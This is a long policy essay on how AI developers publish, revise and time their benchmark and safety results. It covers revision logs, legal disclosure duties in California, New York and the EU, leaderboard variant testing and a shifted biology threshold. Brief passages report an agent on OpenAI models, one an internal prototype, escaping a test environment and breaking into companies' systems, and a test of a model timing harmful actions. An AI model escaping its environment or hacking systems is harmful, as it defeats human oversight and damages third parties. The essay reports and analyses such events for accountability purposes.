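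The published rate fell, as expected. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's original chart gave 15.7 points a year for the period up to Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.7 card, which a commenter on the post quotes, gave 13.6. The new anchor may explain the whole difference, but Anthropic may also have added data, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. A log entry with the old data and the new anchor would have let them do so.

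Anthropic could avoid some of this trouble by expressing gaps as months of progress. The Opus 4.7 card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend. At 13.6 points a year, that is about five months of progress, and it would stay the same if someone moved the anchors again.

The mistake was easy to make because the two models had the same name. OpenAI had a similar problem in August 2026, when it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while some of its products still used the July versions. The card labels the versions by month, which should help later readers tell which one a score belongs to.

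### Versions and vintages

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks to measure their time horizons, so in January 2026 it replaced its first set of tasks with version 1.1. It then re-estimated earlier models' time horizons on the new tasks to avoid a misleading comparison. Suppose a model had a time horizon of four hours on the first set and would have six on the second. If METR had tested only new models on the second set, a new model with a horizon of six hours would have appeared 50% better than the old one, even though the two were equal.

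A new version can go out of date quickly. The longest task in version 1.1 takes people 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. The consultant who noticed the anchor error predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, too long for these tasks to measure reliably.

Government statisticians have dealt with similar problems for decades. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic output before it has all the data, and normally revises it in each of the following two months. Economists keep every version, which they call a vintage, so they can see what people knew on a given date. This matters when they judge an old forecast or decision, because it would be unfair, for example, to criticise a central bank for ignoring a recession that appeared only in later revisions.

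The same applies to a company that released a model on the basis of a score it later corrected. Archived vintages would let a reader judge whether the decision made sense given the figures at the time. If the new figure replaces the old one, the company may look wiser or more careless than it was.

Vintages can also show whether new models tend to look too good at first. Anthropic ran a similar check on the AECI. It recalculated the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend. This is a good test, but Anthropic only described it and did not publish the recalculated values.

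Outsiders have little information about such changes. The LessWrong post estimates from Anthropic's April chart that Mythos Preview scored about 161, and Anthropic put it at 158.3 in May. The anchor, the smaller set of evaluations and the difficulty of reading a chart could have contributed to the difference. Someone who compared the April estimate with June's 161.29 for Mythos 5 would have wrongly concluded that the new model was hardly any better.

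### When revisions lean one way

Economists also study revisions by subtracting the first estimate from the final one and checking whether the average difference is close to zero. If a statistics office makes good use of what it knows, its revisions should be unpredictable. If they are usually upward, the first estimates are too low, and readers can allow for that next time.

A similar check on an AI developer might reveal that it usually corrected its commercial benchmark scores downwards after launch and its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities upwards. Even if each correction were honest, together they would show that the developer's first figures were biased in its favour at launch, when most people were paying attention. If the commercial scores had fallen by two points on average, readers could subtract about two points from the next score the developer published.

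A few revisions could be enough to show whether a developer's errors tend to go one way. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, six independent revisions would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. But revisions with a common cause aren't independent. When Anthropic reran its training-speed test, the results for all eight models with published values changed because of the same problem with processors, so the changes count as roughly one piece of evidence. Seven of the eight values went up, and the average change was 27% by the company's figures. The original results had therefore made the models look less capable than they were, and the test had been part of Anthropic's case that models could not greatly speed up AI research.

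That revision probably changed no conclusions either. Anthropic treats a speedup of more than fourfold as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. The rerun raised Claude Opus 4's speedup from 2.99-fold to 3.95-fold, just below that threshold, and no model crossed it. Anthropic found the fault and published the results itself, although by then it no longer relied on the test to judge the risk.

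Some kinds of revision tend to move scores in one direction even when the developer is unbiased. Better detection of cheating can only lower a score, as it did for Opus 4.6. Fixing a grader that rejects correct answers can only raise a score, as on Cybench, and a better scaffold usually raises it too. Comparing revisions of the same kind is therefore fairer. For example, a reader could check whether a developer finds scaffold improvements as often on its tests of dangerous capabilities as on its tests of commercial ones.

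A more serious problem is that a log omits changes made before publication. If a team looks for bugs when a score is lower than it expected but accepts every score it likes, the remaining errors will mostly inflate its results, and the log won't record the search. A developer can reduce this bias by checking every result in the same way. Anthropic's automated checks on its AI research tests look for broken tools and refusals, which lower scores, as well as cheating, which raises them. But its human reviewers then went through all the top-scoring trials, where they were much more likely to find errors that had raised scores than errors that had lowered them.

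## Does it matter when results are published, and what does the law require?

A revision log begins on the day a developer publishes a result, and the developer chooses that day, usually after seeing the result. Even a true score can mislead people if the developer publishes it only when it makes the company look good, or after customers have signed contracts.

### How the choice of date biases the record

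Suppose two developers each finish a new model every few months and take turns having the better one. If each publishes comparisons only when it is ahead, every published comparison will be accurate and show the publisher winning, although each company trails half the time. Readers would need results from the months in between to see that neither company has a lasting lead.

A developer that has to publish an unwelcome result can pick a day when few people are paying attention. This seems to work in the stock market. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), DellaVigna and Pollet found that share prices at first reacted about 15% less to earnings announced on Fridays than to those announced on other days, then moved more in the following weeks. An AI developer could put a poor result deep inside a 300-page card on the day of an exciting launch.

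Results can also arrive after the decision they should inform. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. Until then, people used the model without the document meant to help them judge it. The first version of the card was six pages long. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google in an open letter of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it had kept them. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card at launch along with a separate report on severe risks.

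### Why statistical agencies announce dates in advance

Government statisticians face the same suspicion, because ministers often want bad news delayed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the date and time of each release well in advance. On 2 November 2012, four days before a presidential election, it reported that unemployment had risen from 7.8% to 7.9%. The date had been on the calendar for months, so nobody could reasonably accuse the bureau of timing the report to hurt the president, and any delay requested by his staff would have been obvious.

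A release calendar also makes a missing figure obvious. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, the bureau could not collect prices, so it never published a consumer price index for October. Users of the index knew that a month was missing and why.

Dye's work implies that developers hide fewer results when readers are more certain that a result exists. Announcing a release date in advance makes readers more certain, because they know that a result is due.

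But a release calendar protects against selective publication only if it specifies which results will be published. The jobs report includes the unemployment rate every month, however bad the rate is. An AI developer that promised "an evaluation report" each quarter could meet every deadline and still drop the benchmark on which its model did worst. To prevent this, it would have to name the tests as well as the dates, and say which model it will test, for example the strongest one its staff are using on the first day of the quarter.

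Labour statisticians have an easier job in one respect, because unemployment doesn't go out of date as a measure the way AI benchmarks do. A developer would need to replace tests that its models had almost solved. It could announce each replacement before running it, and report results from both the old and new tests for one or two rounds so readers could compare them.

### Reports that do not wait for a launch

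Most developers publish results when they release a model, so they control the date. Anthropic now also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to its system cards, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also promises to describe what has changed whenever it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for an update.

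Mowshowitz objects that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive every two months. Anthropic reported that its models gained 13.6 points a year on its capability index in the period up to Opus 4.6. At that pace, they would gain 6.8 points in six months, almost three times the lead that Mythos 5 had over Mythos Preview. The updates between reports should cover some of the gap, but Mowshowitz also suspects that outside reviews of the reports will come too late to influence a release.

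The interval also gives Anthropic more freedom than a fixed release calendar would. Anthropic can publish on any day in a three-month window, so it could hold back a report for up to three months without breaking its policy. It can also change the policy, because the policy is its own.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July and includes a model the company had not released. The cut-off date is useful because readers can see from it that the evidence was at least 17 days old when the report was published. Including the unreleased model is more important, because a system card tied to a launch would have left it out.

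Developers often use models for some time before selling them, and the unreleased ones may be their most capable. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. A rule that required disclosure only at launch would not have made OpenAI publish anything about the prototype's hacking ability before the break-ins, because OpenAI had not launched the prototype.

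Developers can reasonably object to reporting on everything they train. Nobody uses most of the snapshots they save for real work, and early reports would reveal upcoming models to competitors. It might be better to report on a model once staff start to rely on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the US Senate in September for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

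### What the law requires in California, New York and the EU

California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on 1 January 2027, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions a similar law in Illinois. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the Act.

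The table gives the main duties of large developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public at launch | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | Act: summary of training data. Code: summary of the safety report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Filed with officials | Summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Act: technical documents on request. Code: full safety report by launch |
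| Updates | New report for a substantially modified model; changes to the safety framework within 30 days | The same | Code: after important changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | The same | Code: the public summary may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
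| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who checks | Attorney General can sue; no outside check before publication | The same, with a new state office to receive filings | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test the model |

The California Legislature set out the state's main disclosure duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of its wording. In both states, a developer's launch report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and a system card can serve as the report. Neither law requires developers to disclose the number of attempts, the margin of error or the tests they dropped. Developers below the revenue threshold have to list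 details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to report test results.

Both states require a developer to publish the launch report before or when it deploys a model, so Google's three-week delay would probably be illegal today for a model of that size. New York defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that an experimental release is a form of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if the public can use the model.

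The same definition leaves out models that a company keeps to itself. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the legislature removed these assessments from the public part of SB 53 and made the summaries confidential. New York exempts the summaries from its public records law. Only the state would know if a developer missed a quarterly summary.

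Developers also have some control over when a modified model needs a new report. Both laws require large developers to explain in their published safety framework how they decide that a change is substantial enough to need one. A developer that sets a high threshold could therefore make many small improvements without publishing new results, although anyone can read the framework and criticise the threshold.

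### How much a false statement would cost

California and New York ban AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These laws might therefore prohibit an unjustified claim that a model couldn't help to make a biological weapon, but they almost certainly don't prohibit inflating a coding score.

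Consumer law may cover the coding score. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said testing found the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

Fines in the two states are small for companies of this size. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation and lets only the Attorney General sue. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million, compared with $1 million and $3 million now. If a false claim is worth $10 million to a developer, it would still be profitable after a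 single $1 million fine, even if the state were certain to find out. Both states' penalty clauses apply only to large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, it would be 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, and even a 5% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $75 million. But the fine applies to breaches of the AI Act and misleading answers to official requests for information, so a false sentence in a public system card would not necessarily lead to one. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026.

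### Who checks the reports

An earlier version of SB 53 included independent audits starting in 2030, but late amendments removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. California has since begun to restore outside checks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two newly signed laws, one setting up a framework for independent verifiers and the other a state register of AI auditors. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, not yet law, that would go further and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

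New York may be able to require more disclosure without new legislation. The state's new office can write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could in principle require developers to report how many times they ran each test, or to publish on fixed dates.

A developer that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office its full safety report, including at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the developer to cherry-pick. Signatories are also expected to use outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified ones. Under the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model. The public sees only a summary, so the EU's system makes developers' estimates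 more credible mainly to officials.

### Voluntary promises and bills in Washington

The US government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a system in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the main companies agreed to the resulting framework in August. The White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials may learn a great deal from early access, but outsiders who can't see the framework won't know what it means for a model to have gone through it.

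On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four parts: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls include monitoring what models can do during training, so the accord covers models that the launch reports required by state laws leave out. However, none of the four parts requires a company to publish results.

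Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

The accord now has dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can now check whether a company names an auditor on time, which they couldn't do in September. They will learn about its models only if the auditor or the company publishes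 something.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. The table shows the proposals most relevant to disclosure. None is law as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Would it require outside testing or audits? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Yes, by government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment |
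| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Bill | Yes, through independent verification organisations, with approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Bill from July, revised in November | Yes, through independent verification organisations |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Policy outline | Yes, through independent audits before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act, Representative Ted Lieu | Bill | Not its purpose; it concerns shutdowns and incident reports |

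Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. Its sponsors had published an outline two weeks before the draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would close the gap around internal models most directly, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic might release nine more models in that time at its present pace.

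The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed tiers. As introduced in July, it would require developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a false statement left uncorrected for 90 days could cost a developer up to $90 million, compared with $1 million in California.

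According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Cantwell's framework would give qualified auditors the access they need and require developers to disclose material risks. Lieu's bill, like a launch-day report, misses problems that arise before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

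Requiring outside tests is easier than designing good ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations that measure what testers want to measure are still very hard to build.

### Does a stock market listing make false claims more costly?

Investors can sue over statements that the state AI laws don't cover. US securities law bans false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, which could include a benchmark score. The main ban, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, with telling investors that its AI completed purchases without human help when people were doing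 practically all of the work.

A listing still increases a company's potential liability for false claims. Buyers who relied on the rule would have to prove that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly. But if the registration document for a share offering contains an important falsehood, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving intent. The sums can also be much larger than a fine under SB 53. Suppose a false claim raises the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, or $5 billion, and a tenth of the shares change hands before the truth comes out. The buyers have overpaid by about $500 million, which is more than the $200 million needed to deter a lie that is worth $10 million and has a 5% chance of exposure.

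Securities law is less effective against omissions. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over an omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements unless the omission made a statement misleading. A developer that leaves out a benchmark is therefore fairly safe, but it takes more of a risk if it calls its model the best programmer on the market while hiding a test where a rival did better. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague boasts, which gives companies a reason to write "outstanding reasoning" instead of a number that someone could check.

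With dangerous capabilities, the incentive may be the opposite, because a company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue if the risk materialises. This might help explain why Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for speeding up AI research, a day after reporting in its system card that Mythos 5.2 was below that threshold. The company's expectations of future models may fully explain the difference. But a developer's lawyers have good reason to prefer a cautious estimate in a share prospectus, regardless of what its researchers write in a system card.

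### Do deadlines and legal duties make the documents worse?

A fixed date can force a developer to publish before it has finished checking. Anthropic's early corrections to its Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards give this worry some support. But both cards came out with a launch, which is a harder deadline to meet than a calendar date because competitors and customers are waiting and the date may move at short notice. A team that knows in January that a report is due in June can plan its checks.

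The EU Code sensibly allows for reports that aren't ready. If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. A developer could publish the scores from its named tests on the due date, with margins of error, as economic statisticians do with their first estimates, and take another few weeks to interpret them.

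The complaint that legal duties produce lawyerly documents is harder to answer. California and New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by making few firm promises. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as public goals, not commitments, and asks whether it did so to avoid violating these laws. The ban on misleading statements similarly encourages developers to write "We believe the risk is low", which is much less useful than "the model failed all 20 tasks" but much harder to prove false.

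Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report the number of attempts, the excluded runs and the margin of error, instead of requiring more assurances. These figures leave little room for careful wording, and reporting them would take little work because any competent team already has them.

Even a hurried or evasive report is more useful to critics than an unpublished one, because readers can point out contradictions and the developer can correct them in a revision log. The redaction rules in California and New York have a similar benefit. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true.

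Because the summaries on internal models are confidential, only the officials who receive them can tell when a developer has missed a deadline. Either state could let the public check too by listing which developers had filed and when, without revealing anything in the summaries.

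## How can a developer disclose its methods and still mislead?

A developer that publishes on time and describes every test accurately can still give readers the wrong idea of what its model can do. For example, it can decide which true statements to publish, or what counts as a dangerous result, after it has seen the results. The table lists six ways this can happen, some of which need no dishonest intent.

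| What the developer does | What it discloses | What stays hidden | Effect on the estimate | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests many variants and publishes the best | The winner's score | The number of variants and their scores | Too high | Every variant's score |
| Tests a different version from the one it releases | The score and perhaps a version name | How the two versions differ | Usually too high for the product | The released version's score |
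| Picks benchmarks or rivals' settings afterwards | The scores in the table | Dropped tests and rivals' best settings | Too high compared with rivals | A list of all tests, and rivals' own best scores |
| Tries harder on commercial tests than on danger tests | The settings for each test | What more effort would have found | Too low for dangerous abilities | Danger tests rerun with the stronger settings |
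| Moves a threshold as a model nears it | The new definition | Whether the model meets the old one | Rule-out claims look firmer | A verdict under both definitions |
| Buries an awkward result in a long document | Everything | Which results matter most | Closer to the summary's conclusion | A short list of the results that least fit the conclusion |

### Testing 27 variants in private

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. If model A has a score of a and model B a score of b, A should win a share of their contests equal to

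1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning about 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to find out which companies were testing unreleased models under other names. They found ten such models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Companies could keep these scores private, so visitors to the leaderboard could not tell whether a published score was the only result or the best of 27.

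To measure the advantage, the team entered the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team's simulation produced bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

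Arena's *Our response* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. It also correctly points out that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, but a company that picks its highest score is exploiting that random error. The margins in the experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points. With an error that large, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high and appear to win 53% of contests against an equal. Three times as many votes would cut the excess to about 13 points, which is close to Arena's estimate.

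Luck therefore probably explains only a modest advantage. Real differences between the variants could add much more. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true if Arena's voters and the company's customers mean the same thing by "best".

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several members of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena denied favouring large companies and said it had published its rules on private testing in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

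Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena did neither, but it changed some other rules. By September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, had a policy of treating a score based on private testing as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release (LMArena, 2025). Arena also now publishes a list of the models it has retired from voting. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

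Private testing continues in 2026. Arena's latest rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before testing is complete. New votes will gradually remove the luck from the winning variant's score, but readers still don't learn how many others it beat.

### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

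When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, which put it second. The programmer Simon Willison at first reported this as Maverick's own position, then added in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he had missed the wording and that the model Meta released was not the one that had been scored.

Meta had disclosed that the tested version was experimental, but Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it, below older models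 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the model's name included "Experimental". But in January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is more serious than one confusing leaderboard entry, because anyone who sees a table of scores under one model's name will assume that a single model achieved them all. LeCun was leaving to start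 his own company, so he was freer to speak than most employees but not a neutral observer.

Arena has since made this harder to repeat. Under the April rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and must release it within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ. The April rules still let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, but the latest rules leave out that permission.

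Companies can have good reasons to test one version and sell another. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A biology score for the unrestricted model would have given most customers very little information about the product they could use. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing scores for both versions, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench.

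### Choosing the comparison after seeing the scores

Suppose a developer compares its new model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. The developer's model will come first on about ten. A launch post that shows only those results will make the model look better than its rival at everything, even if every score is correct and the post discloses the full test settings.

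A benchmark's absence from the post proves little without an explanation, because developers also drop benchmarks for good reasons, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If the developer listed every benchmark it ran, readers could see which results it left out of the post.

A developer can also skew a comparison through the settings behind a rival's score. Tools more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the chart-reading test Chartography. If a developer gave its own model tools and copied a rival's score from a page that reported results without them, its model could appear to lead by more than 40 points when the two were equally good. A footnote saying "rival scores as published by their developers" would be accurate but would not help most readers.

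Testing a new model and its rival in the same scaffold can still favor the new model, because its developer has probably spent months adjusting the scaffold to suit it. The developer could instead report two scores for the rival, one from the shared scaffold and one that the rival's developer published using its own settings. If the new model beats both, the choice of settings probably doesn't explain its lead.

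### Trying harder on some tests than on others

A company usually wants its model to do well on a coding benchmark and has mixed feelings about a high score on a weapons test. It could run the coding benchmark with a carefully tuned scaffold, a million tokens and ten attempts, and the weapons test with a basic prompt and one attempt. Even if it reported these settings, readers could not tell how well the model would have done on the weapons test with the stronger setup.

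Weak elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's low scores had not been good evidence of that.

Elicitation can also be weak by accident. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic 2026, policy page). Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

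The same review shows how deadlines can affect elicitation. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, so it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Engineers have commercial reasons to keep improving a model's coding performance throughout development, but a company may give a weapons test much less attention and run it close to a deadline. The test would then tend to understate the model's ability, even if everyone involved wanted an accurate answer.

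In February 2026, Anthropic admitted a similar weakness in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Poor elicitation had undermined the company's confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Mowshowitz concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that people should proceed as if future models had this ability. That seems sensible, because a low score on a weak test is little evidence that a model lacks the ability.

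A developer could show uneven effort by listing the scaffold, token budget and number of attempts behind its best commercial results beside those used in its danger tests. It could also rerun a few danger tests with the stronger settings. This would not always work, because a scaffold built for writing software may not help plan a laboratory experiment. But if the scores rose sharply, readers would know not to rely on the original scores.

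### Moving a threshold two days before a release

Developers write thresholds for dangerous capabilities before they know how models will reach them, so they sometimes have good reason to revise those thresholds. A revision is hardest to trust when a model is about to be judged against the new threshold.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model had met the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, but under the new definition it must be able to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May (Diaconu, *Claude Opus 4.8 Released*) and used the new definition in the model's card.

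Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", though the card called the change a clarification. The new definition is more specific in some ways. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in footnotes that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise need to recruit from could mean hundreds.

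Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, which weakens the policy, and that it wrongly treats a shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that matters. He also thinks "revision", the policy's own word, describes the change better than "clarification".

Another critic questions Anthropic's decision not to run a full new set of tests for Opus 4.8, which it made because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos on two of the card's biology tests, one on getting past the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and the other on predicting the properties of RNA. Anthropic discounted both results. The critic was not confident that Anthropic should have skipped new tests when the threshold had also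 changed.

The new wording probably did not change the verdict on Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had already placed Mythos Preview, which scored higher on Anthropic's capability index, below the old threshold. The change was more likely to matter for the stronger Mythos 5, which followed within two weeks. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic alone decided that its arguments about earlier models still applied. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by judging Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 under both definitions, or by keeping the old definition until it had released the models it was already testing.

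Anthropic had also clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April, the same month as the card for Mythos Preview. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the growth of capabilities. That was arguably the more natural reading of the original text, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. If researchers produce twice as much but lack the computing power to test their ideas, capabilities might grow only 1.3 times as fast.

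OpenAI handled a similar decision differently in August 2026. Its threshold for "Critical" cyber ability covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not placed GPT-5.6 at that level, and after the Hugging Face break-in in July, critics asked what would meet the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

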